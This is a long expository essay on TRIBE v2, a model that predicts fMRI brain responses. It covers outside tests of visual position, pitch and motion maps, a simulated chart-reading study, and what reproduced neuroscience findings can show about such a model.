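d'Ascoli and colleagues chose their own test cases, and nearly all of them compare one kind of stimulus with another: faces with places, speech with natural sounds, sentences with word lists. But the cortex also responds to where an image falls on the retina, how high a tone is and what a person is trying to do. During 2026, researchers outside Meta began to test TRIBE v2 on such things. Strawa looked for the brain's maps of visual position and pitch, and for its motion area. Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026), in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, simulated an experiment on how people read charts.

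### Maps of position and pitch

Each neuron in the early visual areas responds to a small patch of the view, called its receptive field. As *Topological Receptive Field Model for Human Retinotopic Mapping* (2021) explains, nearby neurons have receptive fields at nearby places in the view, so the cortex contains a distorted map of it, an arrangement called retinotopy. Researchers describe a position on the map by its polar angle, the direction from the point of gaze (like the hour on a clock face), and its eccentricity, the distance from that point. Things to the left of the point of gaze activate the right hemisphere, and vice versa.

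Experimenters measure the map by showing people flickering checkerboard patterns. The dataset behind *Neural network-based encoding in free-viewing fMRI with gaze-aware models* (2026) includes scans of people watching wedges that turned around the centre of the screen and rings that grew or shrank. The signal at each vertex rises when a wedge passes that vertex's part of the view, so the timing of the response gives the polar angle. The timing of the response to the rings gives the eccentricity.

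Auditory cortex has a similar map for pitch, called tonotopy, in which neighbouring places prefer neighbouring frequencies. In the version that Strawa tested, the preferred frequency in primary auditory cortex (A1) falls from the rear inner end to the front outer end. The motion area, MT+, is a small patch on the side of the brain that responds more to moving things than to stationary ones. Comparing responses to moving and still dots is enough to locate it.

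### What averaging over the picture removes

TRIBE v2 seemed likely to fail at retinotopy. V-JEPA 2 divides each four-second stretch of video into 256 patches at 32 time steps and describes each patch at each step with a list of numbers, but the rest of the model receives only the average of these 8,192 lists.

Suppose the picture had only two patches, and a patch had the value 1 if it showed a checkerboard and 0 if it was blank. The average would be (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 with the checkerboard on the left and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 with it on the right. The rest of the model gets the same input in both cases, so it has to predict the same response.

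In a real network like V-JEPA 2, a patch's embedding can also reflect its position and surroundings, so some information about "left" might survive the averaging. Failure was therefore likely but not certain.

A different encoding model gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost when position is discarded. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) modelled the brain responses of 66 people who had watched the same two films. The initial model averaged the output of a neural network's first layer over the whole picture, which left 64 numbers per frame and explained little of the activity in visual regions. Keeping the spatial layout improved the predictions substantially, although some of the gain may have come from having more information in general, not just position.

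Averaging should lose much less information about motion. The list for a patch can record that something in it is moving, and the average of many such lists will still record movement.

It gives no reason to expect a failure with pitch. The speech network's embeddings can describe all the frequencies present at a given moment, and the software downsamples the embeddings over time but never averages over frequency. If a tone lasts long enough, its pitch could in principle reach the part of the model that predicts the brain response.

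### Strawa's predictions and the stand-in model

Strawa stated four hypotheses before running the model:

1. It would show no difference between the left and right halves of the view and no map of polar angle.
2. It would show something like a map of eccentricity, because the average changes as a ring grows, even without any information about position.
3. Moving dots would produce the strongest response in MT+.
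4. Pitch could go either way. The design doesn't average over frequency, but the training recordings contain mostly speech and film sound.

The stimuli were close to those that researchers use with people: turning wedges, growing and shrinking rings, checkerboards that flickered on one side of the screen, and dots that moved along lines from the centre or stayed still. For pitch, Strawa used tones that rose or fell through five octaves, from 175 Hz to 5.6 kHz, in ten bands of half an octave. Both directions are necessary because the response lags behind the sound. A late response looks like a preference for higher frequencies when the tones rise and for lower ones when they fall, so fitting both together separates the delay from the preference.

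For each vertex in the early visual areas, Strawa then looked for the receptive field that best explained the predicted responses, using the usual model for human scans:

response at time *t* = Σ *s*(*x*, *y*, *t*) × exp(−[(*x* − *x*₀)² + (*y* − *y*₀)²] / 2σ²)

Here *s* is 1 at the screen positions the checkerboard covers at that moment and 0 elsewhere, *x*₀ and *y*₀ are the centre of the receptive field, and σ is its size. If the model had a retinotopic map, the fitted centres would shift smoothly across the cortex and agree with a published map of the average human brain.

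A faulty analysis could also fail to find a map, so Strawa first ran everything on a stand-in, an artificial model with known responses. One version had built-in maps of position and pitch. The other had no maps. Its visual vertices responded only to overall properties of the image, such as how much of the screen was flickering, and its auditory vertices responded only to whether there was a sound. Both versions had a built-in response to motion.

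| Measure | Stand-in with maps | Stand-in without maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right effect in V1 (*d*) | 2.73 | 0.01 | 0.048 |
| Polar angle, correlation with human map | 0.997 | −0.01 | −0.024 |
| Receptive fields in the correct half of the view | 100% | 52–57% | 61% |
| Eccentricity, correlation with human map | 0.991 | 0.01 to 0.12 | −0.129 |
| Pitch gradient along A1 (correlation) | −0.99 | +0.12 | −0.067 |
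| Spread of preferred frequencies (octaves) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| Motion effect in MT+ (*d*) | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.31 |

The first two columns show that the analysis finds maps when they exist and usually avoids false positives. TRIBE v2 resembles the stand-in without maps on nearly every row.

### No map of the visual field

In people, V1 responds more strongly to a checkerboard on the opposite side of the view than to one on the same side, which is one of the most basic findings in vision research. In TRIBE v2's V1, the effect size *d* for this comparison (the difference between the two average responses divided by their spread) was 0.048. Strawa tested this against randomly rotated brain maps (the spin test) and found it well within what chance would produce (*p* = 0.237).

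The fitted polar angles were also unrelated to the human map (*p* = 0.595). The result held up when Strawa made the wedges narrower or wider, redrew the stimuli at other sizes, or removed the audio input.

The averaging is a more likely reason for the model's failure on checkerboards than their abstractness. Checkerboards are unlike anything in an episode of *Friends*, but the moving dots were just as abstract, and the model handled them well. Strawa didn't alter the model to test whether the averaging was the cause.

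In one measurement, the predicted response seemed to differ between parts of the wedge's turn, even though the pattern across the cortex doesn't form a map. A turning wedge points in any given direction once per turn but has the same orientation twice, since it is vertical at both twelve and six o'clock. A response to position should therefore repeat once per turn, and a response to orientation twice. Of the signal at these two rhythms, 74 percent followed the once-per-turn rhythm, compared with 60 percent in the stand-in with a planted map. Strawa suggests that this could be a general response in time with the stimulus, or a coarse trace of position that the comparison with the human map missed.

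A method from *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference* (Bracher, Intes and Radev, 2026) might help to decide between these. Bracher and colleagues had language models write news headlines with set levels of six properties, including emotional tone, certainty and formality. They converted the headlines to speech, ran them through TRIBE v2, and trained a second network that could approximately recover the six levels from the predicted brain maps. One could train a similar network to recover the angle of the wedge. Success would show that some information about position had survived the averaging, but not that it was in the right place. Bracher and colleagues also didn't compare their maps with human scans.

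The eccentricity results are harder to interpret because they depended on how Strawa drew the rings:

| Ring stimulus | Correlation with human map | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Original, frame set to 10 degrees | −0.129 | 0.724 |
| Same, with the flickering area held constant | 0.469 | 0.014 |
| Frame set to 5 degrees | 0.440 | 0.012 |
| Frame set to 20 degrees | 0.755 | 0.001 |

A picture in a scanner has a definite size on the retina, which depends on the screen and its distance from the eye. A video file has no such size, so Strawa had to choose how many degrees the frame stood for, and that choice changed the drawing. Someone who had tried only the last version might have concluded that TRIBE v2 contains a map of eccentricity. Strawa attributes the gradient to some overall property of the image that changes along with eccentricity, such as the width of the ring or its closeness to the edge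 of the frame. The flickering area can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation appeared even when that area was constant. Strawa doesn't rule out a weak but genuine signal, but a single ring stimulus isn't enough to establish a map in this model.

Strawa suggests that a future version would need to keep the spatial layout through to the final prediction. That may not be enough, because people usually move their eyes while watching a film. An actor on the left of the screen appears in the left of the viewer's visual field only when the viewer is looking further to the right. A model trained on such recordings would need data on where each person was looking to learn a map of the retina. The gaze-aware models in *Neural network-based encoding in free-viewing fMRI with gaze-aware models* use such data, but they improved predictions only for some people and some regions.

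The early visual areas of TRIBE v2 do have some preferences. Bladon and Bent also worked backwards from predicted responses to make pictures for V1, V2, V3 and V4. The pictures for V1 were dense fields of small edges, while those for V4 had curves two to three times as large, which is the right progression. The areas were hard to separate, though. The picture made for V2 drove V1 slightly more than V2 (0.158 against 0.138), and the one made for V3 drove V4 more than V3. In human scans, researchers usually draw the borders between these areas where the map of polar angle reverses. Without that map, TRIBE v2 can't be used to draw them.

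### No map of pitch

Auditory cortex in TRIBE v2 responded clearly to the tones, and activity in A1 fell well below its usual level during silence. But auditory cortex responded to all the tones in much the same way. Across the central and surrounding auditory areas, the middle half of the preferred frequencies covered only 0.14 octaves, or less than two semitones, whereas each band in the stimulus was six semitones wide. A1 also showed no frequency gradient along its length (*p* = 0.418 in the spin test).

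Strawa checked whether loudness could explain the narrow spread, since people hear some frequencies as louder than others at the same physical amplitude. Correcting the tones for loudness made no real difference. Coarse resolution isn't a good explanation either. A1 has only about 45 vertices, which would make a fine gradient hard to detect, but the stand-in produced a two-octave spread under the same analysis.

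Averaging over the picture can't be responsible, so the cause remains unknown. Strawa mentions as possible causes the training recordings, the features that the speech network supplies, and the way TRIBE v2 combines them over time. It seems plausible to me that the first two act together. Speech and film sound mix many frequencies at once, which makes it hard to learn separate responses to each, and it makes some sense for a network built for speech to treat a word the same in a high voice and a low one.

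The results for speech are more favourable, but not only for TRIBE v2. In *RABBiT*, Moussa and Toneva (2026) trained a model about one-eightieth the size of TRIBE v2 on six people watching *Friends*, using only the soundtrack. On recordings of 324 new people listening to stories, the smaller model predicted the group response in auditory and language regions more accurately than TRIBE v2 did. Both models can therefore predict a good deal about how auditory cortex responds to a story, but they don't need a map of pitch to do so. Nobody seems to have tested the smaller model on Strawa's tones.

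### Motion in the right place

The moving dots had a much larger effect in MT+ (*d* = 4.31, *p* = 0.001) than in the rest of the cortex (*d* = 0.67). Strawa also found that MT+, which covers only 0.42 percent of the cortex, contained 22 percent of the vertices in the top 1 percent for motion selectivity.

This result is better than it sounds because MT+ is small. The list contains one percent of the 20,484 vertices, or about 205, and MT+ has only about 86, so MT+ could have made up at most 42 percent of the list. About 45 of its vertices, or roughly half, were on the list, compared with about one expected by chance.

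Two earlier results were consistent with this. When d'Ascoli and colleagues split the model's final layer into independent spatial patterns, one of the top five matched the motion area in a database of published brain studies. Bladon and Bent's pictures for area MT, the core of MT+, contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. Because the pictures were still, Bladon and Bent couldn't tell whether the model responded to motion or only to things that suggest it. Strawa's comparison used dots in both conditions, so the difference is much more likely to reflect motion itself.

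Strawa's videos had a silent audio track. When Strawa removed it, the share of the most motion-selective vertices that lay in MT+ fell from 22.0 to 10.7 percent. The effect size fell less, from 4.31 to 3.25. A person hears nothing in either case, but the model receives an embedding of silence with the track and a row of zeros without it. Even without the track, MT+ contained about 25 times as many of these vertices as its share of the cortex would predict. It is worth simulating a silent visual experiment both ways, particularly if the size or extent of a region matters.

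*NEvo* (2026) offers further evidence that averaging still allows this kind of selectivity. Its encoding model also averages V-JEPA 2's output over space, yet researchers used it to generate videos with a high predicted response in chosen visual regions. These responses are the model's own predictions, so they don't show that the videos would have the same effect on a person.

### Bubble charts and surface charts

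Nasirzadeh Orang and While tested TRIBE v2 on a less familiar experiment. In 2018, Walden and colleagues scanned 20 people answering questions about bubble charts, which show each data point as a separate disc, and three-dimensional surface charts, which show the data as a shaded landscape. They suspected that the brain might process a landscape more easily, for evolutionary reasons, and found stronger responses to surface charts in regions along the underside of the brain.

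One experiment used colour charts and the other used grayscale charts. Each had 60 matched pairs, or 120 images. Nasirzadeh Orang and While obtained the original images and turned each into a silent three-second video. They took this procedure from *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026), in which Meta researchers warn that motionless video is "significantly out-of-distribution" for the model. For every pair, Nasirzadeh Orang and While subtracted the predicted response to the bubble chart from the predicted response to the surface chart, then averaged the differences within anatomical regions.

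The comparison with the human result covers only the direction of each difference. The sizes aren't comparable because the original study's z-scores reflect variation among people, and TRIBE v2 predicts the response of a single average person.

| Experiment | Region | Stronger in people | Predicted difference (surface − bubble) | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Left superior lateral occipital | Surface | +0.056 | Yes |
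| Colour | Right temporal occipital fusiform | Surface | +0.041 | Yes |
| Colour | Left temporal occipital fusiform | Surface | +0.019 | Yes |
| Colour | Left inferior lateral occipital | Surface | −0.030 | No |
| Colour | Left superior parietal | Bubble | +0.038 | No |
| Colour | Left middle frontal | Bubble | −0.011 | Yes |
| Colour | Right anterior cingulate | Bubble | −0.017 | Yes |
| Colour | Right precentral | Bubble | −0.021 | Yes |
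| Colour | Left occipital pole | Bubble | −0.087 | Yes |
| Grayscale | Left superior lateral occipital | Surface | +0.142 | Yes |
| Grayscale | Right fusiform | Surface | +0.095 | Yes |
| Grayscale | Left middle frontal | Surface | +0.012 | Yes |
| Grayscale | Right superior frontal | Surface | −0.011 | No |
| Grayscale | Right cuneus | Bubble | −0.049 | Yes |

The model matched the direction in 7 of 9 regions for colour and 4 of 5 for grayscale, or 11 of 14 in all. If each match were a coin toss, the probability of 11 or more would be

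(364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 470 / 16,384 ≈ 0.029

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 11, 12, 13 and 14 matches. Chance would do this well only about 3 percent of the time.

But the 14 regions aren't independent. Eight of them are in visual cortex, where neighbouring areas tend to respond alike, and some regions appear in both experiments. One simple difference between the charts, such as the amount of shading, could determine several results at once. If the 14 regions carried only as much information as seven independent ones, a comparable score would be five or six out of seven. The probability of scoring at least five by chance is 23 percent, and the probability of scoring at least six is 6 percent.

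The count also leaves out false alarms. Nasirzadeh Orang and While looked only at regions where Walden and colleagues had reported a difference, so a large predicted difference anywhere else doesn't count against the model. For example, in the colour experiment, people's left superior parietal region responded more strongly to bubble charts, while the model predicted a stronger response to surface charts. The model predicted the same preference in grayscale, by 0.146, which is larger than any value in the table. The human study reported no cluster there in grayscale, so it doesn't directly contradict that prediction, and the count doesn't include it as a miss.

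The model predicted the correct direction about as often for the frontal regions (four of five) as for the visual ones (seven of eight). But the differences it predicted for the frontal regions were tiny, at 0.011 to 0.021, while the middle 95 percent of its responses to a sample film ranged from −0.35 to 0.54. The narrow confidence intervals add little evidence, because they measure variation between charts, not between people. The interval for the right superior frontal region ran from −0.013 to −0.010, so the model consistently predicted the wrong direction there.

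### The missing task

Walden and colleagues' participants had to answer a question about each chart. Some questions required finding a value shown on the chart, and others required reasoning about several values. TRIBE v2 received only the charts, without the questions.

Both charts in a pair came with the same question, so the subtraction should remove most of the response to reading it. The subtraction can't remove a difference in how hard the question was to answer with each chart, and people performed differently with the two types. Someone who has to compare six discs one by one may keep more in mind, and take longer to choose an answer, than someone looking at a single slope. Frontal regions contribute to this work, which could explain why the model predicted so little there.

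Adding the question is difficult because the model would process typed text as speech and printed text only as a visual pattern. The model would not answer even a well-presented question, because its training recordings come from people who watched and listened. D'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the brain as a "passive observer".

Nasirzadeh Orang and While doubt that the missing task explains the parietal result, because that region is usually associated with processing visual space. But the task and visual space are hard to separate here, because reading a bubble chart means moving one's eyes and attention from disc to disc. The model lacks the task and, judging by Strawa's results, most of the spatial processing. A bubble chart also stores much of its data in the positions of the discs, so the model might make almost the same prediction for two charts with the same discs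 in different places. This would be easy to check.

In the colour experiment, each surface condition needed two charts side by side. This made the image wider, and the software squeezed it to fit a fixed frame, which may be one reason the grayscale results were clearer. Nasirzadeh Orang and While had to leave out the original study's findings in the cerebellum and deeper structures because the released model covers only the cortex.

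Predicted brain responses could still be useful for forecasting behaviour that the model can't simulate. Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, tested this with memorability, the likelihood that people will later recognize a short video. The study compared TRIBE v2's predicted responses with the V-JEPA 2 embeddings from which the model derives them. Rodrigues had planned to show that the predicted responses would do better on 499 clips from the Memento10k collection. They did worse, with a rank correlation of 0.544 against 0.594. On 820 clips from another collection, VideoMem, they did better, at 0.415 against 0.368. The reversal held when Rodrigues divided the clips differently, but nobody had predicted it. The model's familiarity with the clips doesn't explain it, since the BoldMoments clips in TRIBE v2's training data came from Memento10k, where the predicted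 responses did worse.

### What kind, where and what for

TRIBE v2 does best when an experiment depends on what kind of stimulus a person receives, such as a face or a house, moving or still dots, or a landscape of data or a set of discs. It does badly when the result depends on where the stimulus is, and it cannot represent what the viewer is doing with the stimulus. Pitch fits this division less well. Strawa groups it with position because the brain lays out both as maps, but pitch is as much a property of the stimulus as movement is. The model's failure on pitch suggests that it may also miss finer differences within a single kind of stimulus, even when nothing in its design obviously removes them.

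The division also rules out many of the tasks in Individual Brain Charting. Finger tapping, gambling and navigating a virtual town depend on what the participant does, and a video of the same screen would leave most of that out.

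## What a reproduced finding shows about the model

If TRIBE v2 predicts that the fusiform face area responds more to faces than to places, as scans of real people show, the match is some evidence that TRIBE v2 is a good model of the brain. It adds almost nothing to the evidence that the area itself responds more to faces, because nobody took new brain measurements to get the result.

### Replicating a finding and validating a model

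In a direct replication, researchers repeat the original procedure as closely as they can with new participants. They might show fifteen more people the faces and objects that Kanwisher and colleagues used in 1997, to check whether the original result was a fluke. In a conceptual replication, they test the same claim by other means, such as films instead of photographs or electrodes instead of a scanner. If the replication succeeds, the claim doesn't depend on one method, but if it fails, the change of method could be the reason.

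A simulated localizer, which uses the original pictures with different timing and no task, is neither kind of replication, because a replication needs participants whose brains could contradict the finding. The only brain responses behind TRIBE v2's prediction are the recordings of the 25 people in its training data. If their face areas hadn't responded to faces, the model could hardly have learned that they do, so a match is indirect evidence about those 25 people. But a researcher who wants that evidence can avoid the model's errors by labelling the faces in the films and analysing the recordings directly.

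d'Ascoli and colleagues used published findings as an answer key for their model. This is reasonable, but the model's answers can't then confirm the key. When a simulation that Jain and colleagues describe contradicted a published result on how the brain forgets context, the researchers looked for the fault in the language model and found it there. If researchers counted every match as support for a finding and every mismatch as a fault in the model, no simulation could ever count against the finding.

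### An argument for trusting new simulations

Meta announced that TRIBE v2 would let researchers "test theories without requiring human subjects". To do that, they would have to rely on simulations of experiments that nobody has run on people. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't spell out why the reproduced findings would justify this, but the natural argument goes as follows:

1. TRIBE v2 did not train on the experiments it reproduced.
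2. It would probably not have matched their results without capturing something real about the brain's organization.
3. A model that succeeds on known results will also succeed on unknown ones.

### Old responses in new experiments

The claim about training is largely true. None of the four training datasets comes from Individual Brain Charting (IBC), so the people, the scanner and nearly all the stimuli were new to the model. The one clear exception is the contrast between film scenes with and without speech, which used material from a training dataset. The training text of Llama, which supplies the word embeddings, probably includes papers about the fusiform face area, but TRIBE v2 can't draw on them to predict responses to pictures, because Llama receives only the words in a stimulus and the picture experiments have none. The model can learn which part of the cortex responds most to faces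 only by training on brain recordings.

However, the training data contained the effects even though it left out the experiments. The participants' face areas presumably responded to close-ups throughout nearly 270 hours of *Friends* and feature films, so the preference for faces that TRIBE v2 reproduced was already in its training recordings. A defender can reply that an encoding model is supposed to work this way, and that the model still had to generalize the preference from films to silent photographs.

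This is a good reply, but it covers only one sense of "new". The localizers are evidence that TRIBE v2 can handle some experiments that use unfamiliar stimuli to evoke a familiar response. They provide no evidence about experiments that evoke a response people rarely have while watching television, such as the effort of comparing values on a chart.

A stricter test would remove the effect from the training data too. Researchers could discard every scan recorded while writing was on screen or shortly afterwards, retrain the model and see whether the visual word-form area still appeared. Retraining would take fairly little compute, because d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 in a day on a single graphics processor once they had the embeddings.

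### How surprising a match is

A model is unlikely to match the published maps by guessing. Even if it had the right four visual regions and paired them at random with faces, places, bodies and words, it would have only a 1 in 24 chance of getting all four pairs right.

But random guessing is not the only alternative to a good model. A shallow model might link a few broad kinds of stimulus to the right parts of the cortex and capture nothing else about the brain. The evidence from a match depends on how much more likely it is with a good model than with a shallow one:

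odds after the match = odds before × P(match if the model is good) / P(match if it is shallow)

Suppose a good model would reproduce a given finding 90 percent of the time and a shallow one 60 percent. Each independent match then multiplies the odds that the model is good by 1.5. Starting from even odds, one match raises the probability to 60 percent, and nine would raise it to 97 percent. But the nine contrasts that d'Ascoli and colleagues report are far from independent. For example, a model could pass both speech contrasts just by detecting words. The probability after all nine matches therefore lies between 60 and 97 percent.

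The choice of findings matters for the same reason. IBC has 530 contrasts, and d'Ascoli and colleagues don't explain how they chose their nine or whether they tried others. Most of the nine concern famous, strong effects, which a shallow model is also most likely to reproduce. It made sense to start with these because a failure would have revealed a serious problem with the model. Reproducing them suggests that the model isn't broken, but it is weaker evidence that the model is good.

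A simpler model would have been a useful comparison. d'Ascoli and colleagues ran a linear baseline on films and stories, including for people it hadn't trained on, but they report no results for it on any of the nine contrasts. If it produced the same maps, they would be explained by the frozen embeddings and the training recordings, not the transformer. This is plausible because Zhao and colleagues found that a linear model predicted responses to some films about as well as a much larger network.

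d'Ascoli and colleagues also report no simulated experiment in which the correct answer is "no effect". In all nine, people's brains respond differently to the two conditions, so a model that predicts too many differences might still pass. One could defend them by pointing out that most of the 360 parcels in each map have little or no preference, and that the correlation falls if the model predicts strong ones there. This is a real check, but every map also contains a strong effect that can hold the correlation up.

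Epstein and Kanwisher's work on the place area suggests a better test. The area responded about as strongly to an empty room as to the same room with furniture, so a good model should predict almost no difference in its response to the two rooms, but a large difference between either room and a face. False effects are a practical concern because an outside audit of TRIBE v2 found that an apparent map of eccentricity was present or absent depending on how the stimuli were drawn.

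### Significance tests without participants

In an ordinary group study, researchers decide whether an effect is real by comparing it with the variation between people:

*t* = average difference / (*s* / √*N*)

where *N* is the number of participants and *s* is the spread of the difference among them. In unseen-subject mode, TRIBE v2 predicts one average person, so there is no spread to calculate. Running the same experiment for twenty simulated participants would give twenty identical maps, with *s* = 0 and an infinite *t*.

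An analyst can use the variation between stimuli instead, as Nasirzadeh Orang and While did with the charts, but then almost any difference becomes significant with enough stimuli, and running more of them takes very little compute. Suppose the model's average responses to two categories differ by a trivial 0.01, and responses to pictures within a category have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 800 pictures per category, the z-score is 2, which passes the usual threshold. With 8,000, it is 6.3, though the predicted difference is still 0.01.

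Researchers should therefore decide in advance how large a predicted difference must be to count as an effect. For example, they might require it to be at least a tenth of the predicted difference between responses to faces and places.

The model also has a separate output layer for each of the 25 people in its training data, and an analyst could use these layers as 25 simulated participants to check whether a prediction depends on one or two people's recordings. But all 25 layers rely on the same transformer, so they share many of the same errors, and eight of the 25 people only listened to stories. If the model is wrong about a whole category of stimulus, an analyst can find the error only by comparing its predictions with real scans, because no significance test on the predictions alone can reveal it.

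### Simulating a finding that failed

The published findings used to check the model may also be wrong. *Neuroscience findings often can't be replicated* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that follow-up research failed to reproduce the results of several foundational brain imaging studies. Such failures are unlikely to affect the face area, which laboratories routinely find again with localizers, but they matter for less established findings. They could also provide the experiments with no effect that TRIBE v2 still needs to be tested on.

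A failed finding would be suitable only if it concerned the average response to something people saw or heard. In 2022, Scott Marek and colleagues showed that studies linking differences in brain scans to differences in mental ability or mental health often need thousands of participants to replicate. TRIBE v2 can't simulate such a study because it simulates only a single average person.

In a hypothetical case, a study of 16 people found a brain region that responded more to pictures of tools than of toys, but two later studies with 100 people each found no difference. A researcher now runs the original pictures through TRIBE v2.

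If the model predicts the difference, the prediction may be a false alarm, or the later studies may have missed a real effect. The difference could also come from the pictures. If the original tools were longer and thinner than the toys, the region might have responded to shape, and the model could reproduce that response. The researcher can check by running the later studies' pictures through the model too. If the difference disappears with better-matched pictures, the researcher has a possible explanation for why the original study went wrong. The simulation probably couldn't provide one if the original result came from chance noise in 16 scans, because that noise isn't in the pictures.

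If the model predicts no difference, it may be right, or it may be insensitive to that kind of difference. A model that predicted the same response to everything would also reproduce a finding of no difference. The result is useful only if the model has correctly predicted other differences of similar size in the same region.

Some invented numbers show how much the researcher could learn. Suppose that, after the failed replications, the effect has a 10 percent chance of being real, and that TRIBE v2 would predict it 80 percent of the time if it were:

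| How often the model predicts an effect that isn't there | Chance the effect is real if the model predicts it | Chance the effect is real if the model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 3% |
| 5% | 64% | 2% |

A positive simulation would be a good reason to run another study if TRIBE v2 produced few false alarms, but barely a reason to look again if it produced many. Nobody knows its false alarm rate, because nobody has run it on a large set of experiments in which people show no effect.

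Such a set may soon exist. The re:vision initiative, which began in May 2026, invites teams to test published findings from visual neuroscience on a new dataset called LAION-fMRI. Five people each spent about 60 hours in a high-field scanner, viewing 25,052 images between them. The images vary along about 2.5 times as many independent dimensions as those in the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Bao and colleagues and Gifford and colleagues used for their simulations. Teams first check whether a finding replicates in the new recordings. They can then test whether it generalizes to the wider range of images.

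The teams work entirely on a computer and collect no data, but unlike a simulation, their work can replicate a finding because the finding might not hold in the new participants' brain data. The organizers award $2,500 prizes for rigour whether or not the finding replicates, which removes one incentive to report only successes. They also offer $1,000 to original authors who help the team checking their work.

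Researchers could simulate the same findings with TRIBE v2 and publish the predictions before the reports are due on 15 February 2027. Some of the findings will probably fail, and nobody could adjust a simulation to fit results that don't exist yet. It would be sensible to leave out findings that depend on where things appear in the picture, since TRIBE v2 is already known to fail on those.

### From known results to unknown ones

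People normally trust an instrument on new cases after checking it on known ones. Someone who has checked a thermometer in ice water and boiling water will trust it at 40 degrees. Encoding models have had some success on new cases, since researchers have confirmed several of the models' predictions about sentences and photographs by scanning new people.

Reproducing a finding is a reason to trust the model on similar comparisons, but not necessarily on very different ones. The nine reproduced contrasts all compare broad kinds of picture, sound or text, and the model's success on them did not indicate that it would fail on visual position and pitch.

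Models that agree on familiar stimuli can also disagree on others. Suppose that one model of the face area responds to eyes and another responds to round outlines:

| Picture | Model that responds to eyes | Model that responds to round outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Face | High | High |
| House | Low | Low |
| Dinner plate | Low | High |
| Eyes in a square frame | High | Low |

A localizer that shows only faces and houses can't distinguish these models, however many pictures it uses. Any simulated experiment that includes a picture of a plate will give different results depending on which model the researcher chose.

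In October 2026, Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute reported that this happens with leading models of the visual system. Hundreds of them predict the responses of visual neurons about equally well. The researchers used such models to create series of images, with each series designed to make one neuron fire at 11 different rates, some far outside its usual range. They showed the images to monkeys while recording from the neurons. Models that had seemed equally accurate differed in how well their images controlled the neurons.

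TRIBE v2 could be tested in a similar way. It predicted that the face area would respond about four times as strongly to Bladon and Bent's best artificial picture for that area as to a photograph of a face. If the face areas of a few volunteers responded less to the artificial picture than to the photograph, the model would have relied on something that real brains don't respond to.

Researchers can also look for stimuli on which models disagree. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia, argues for these "controversial" stimuli in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), an interview about a review he and his colleagues published in August. If people and models all recognize ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, researchers can't use those digits to tell which model works like a person. They therefore use AI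 to design an ambiguous digit that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and ask people what they see. Kriegeskorte expects the approach to work for other senses and many other brain processes.

Nobody meets such stimuli in daily life, but the same is true of other stimuli used in classic experiments, such as scrambled objects, lists of unrelated words and flickering checkerboards. It would be more reasonable to excuse TRIBE v2 for getting unusual stimuli wrong if it were only meant to predict responses to films.

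The obvious model to compare with TRIBE v2 is the linear baseline that d'Ascoli and colleagues have already built. Researchers could search for pictures or sentences on which the two models' predictions differ most, then scan a few people while presenting them. This would be more informative than another localizer whose result both models might reproduce.

### Prediction and explanation

Even a model that passed all these tests might not explain how the brain works. The neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated this in the *Journal of Neuroscience* on 11 November 2026 and were due to continue four days later at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), which covers the disagreement, reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars in the hope that models of the brain will keep improving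 with more data, as language models did.

Brunton argues that brains evolved to control bodies, and that studying neural computation without a body limits what anyone can learn, according to the session summary in the Society for Neuroscience's *Featured Panel Sessions* (2026). The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* makes the case for embodiment at greater length, using the example of a dead trout. In a current behind a rock, the trout undulates and surges upstream as if it were swimming, moved only by the water and the mechanics of its body. A neural network could learn to reproduce this movement and still reveal nothing about how a trout's brain controls swimming.

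The essay also criticizes models in which information flows only from the senses inwards. The lateral geniculate nucleus, for example, relays signals from the eyes to the cortex, but most of its inputs come from elsewhere, including the visual cortex. Animals also change what they sense by moving. The essay proposes connecting models of neural circuits to simulated bodies with muscles and sensors, and building them in parts that researchers can study separately and then join. Such a model is closest to complete for the fruit fly, because researchers have mapped the wiring of its brain and nerve cord. With a virtual fly, they could simulate how neurons and legs together keep it walking over rough ground.

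Much of this criticism applies to TRIBE v2, whose training data come from people who lay still. Training it on more films would improve its predictions for people watching films, but it wouldn't show what perception is for. The criticism has less force for a narrower question, such as which parts of the cortex respond more to faces than to houses, because researchers answered that question in people who were also lying still.

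Mineault replies that foundation models (large networks that researchers train once and adapt to many uses) are creating a shared supply of data and tools that help turn accurate prediction into an understanding of mechanisms. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that networks trained on enough varied data tend to represent the world in the same way. If brains do too, we should expect a good network to resemble a brain, and the resemblance explains little. The differences are more interesting because they may reveal what is peculiar to the brain.

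Mineault finds plenty of differences between artificial networks and the brain. The networks account for only about half the variance in the responses of neurons in high-level visual cortex, and this figure has barely changed in ten years. Some networks that are better at recognizing images are worse at predicting these responses. He also cites a 2026 study by Muzellec and Kar, who reversed the usual test and tried to predict the activity of network units from that of neurons. This was harder than predicting neurons from units, so the networks seem to contain features that the brain lacks.

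The usual tests of encoding models measure how well a model's features predict brain responses, but not whether the brain uses all of those features. TRIBE v2 could score well even if its embeddings contain many features that no brain uses, as long as they don't worsen its predictions for the test films. Such features could still affect its predictions for unusual stimuli. They might be why Bladon and Bent could raise the predicted response of the face area with fine colour texture that didn't make the picture look more like a face.

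Mineault's approach also requires researchers to know why a model and a brain differ. TRIBE v2's failure to map the visual field is probably a by-product of its software, while its failure on pitch has no such obvious cause and might be more revealing.

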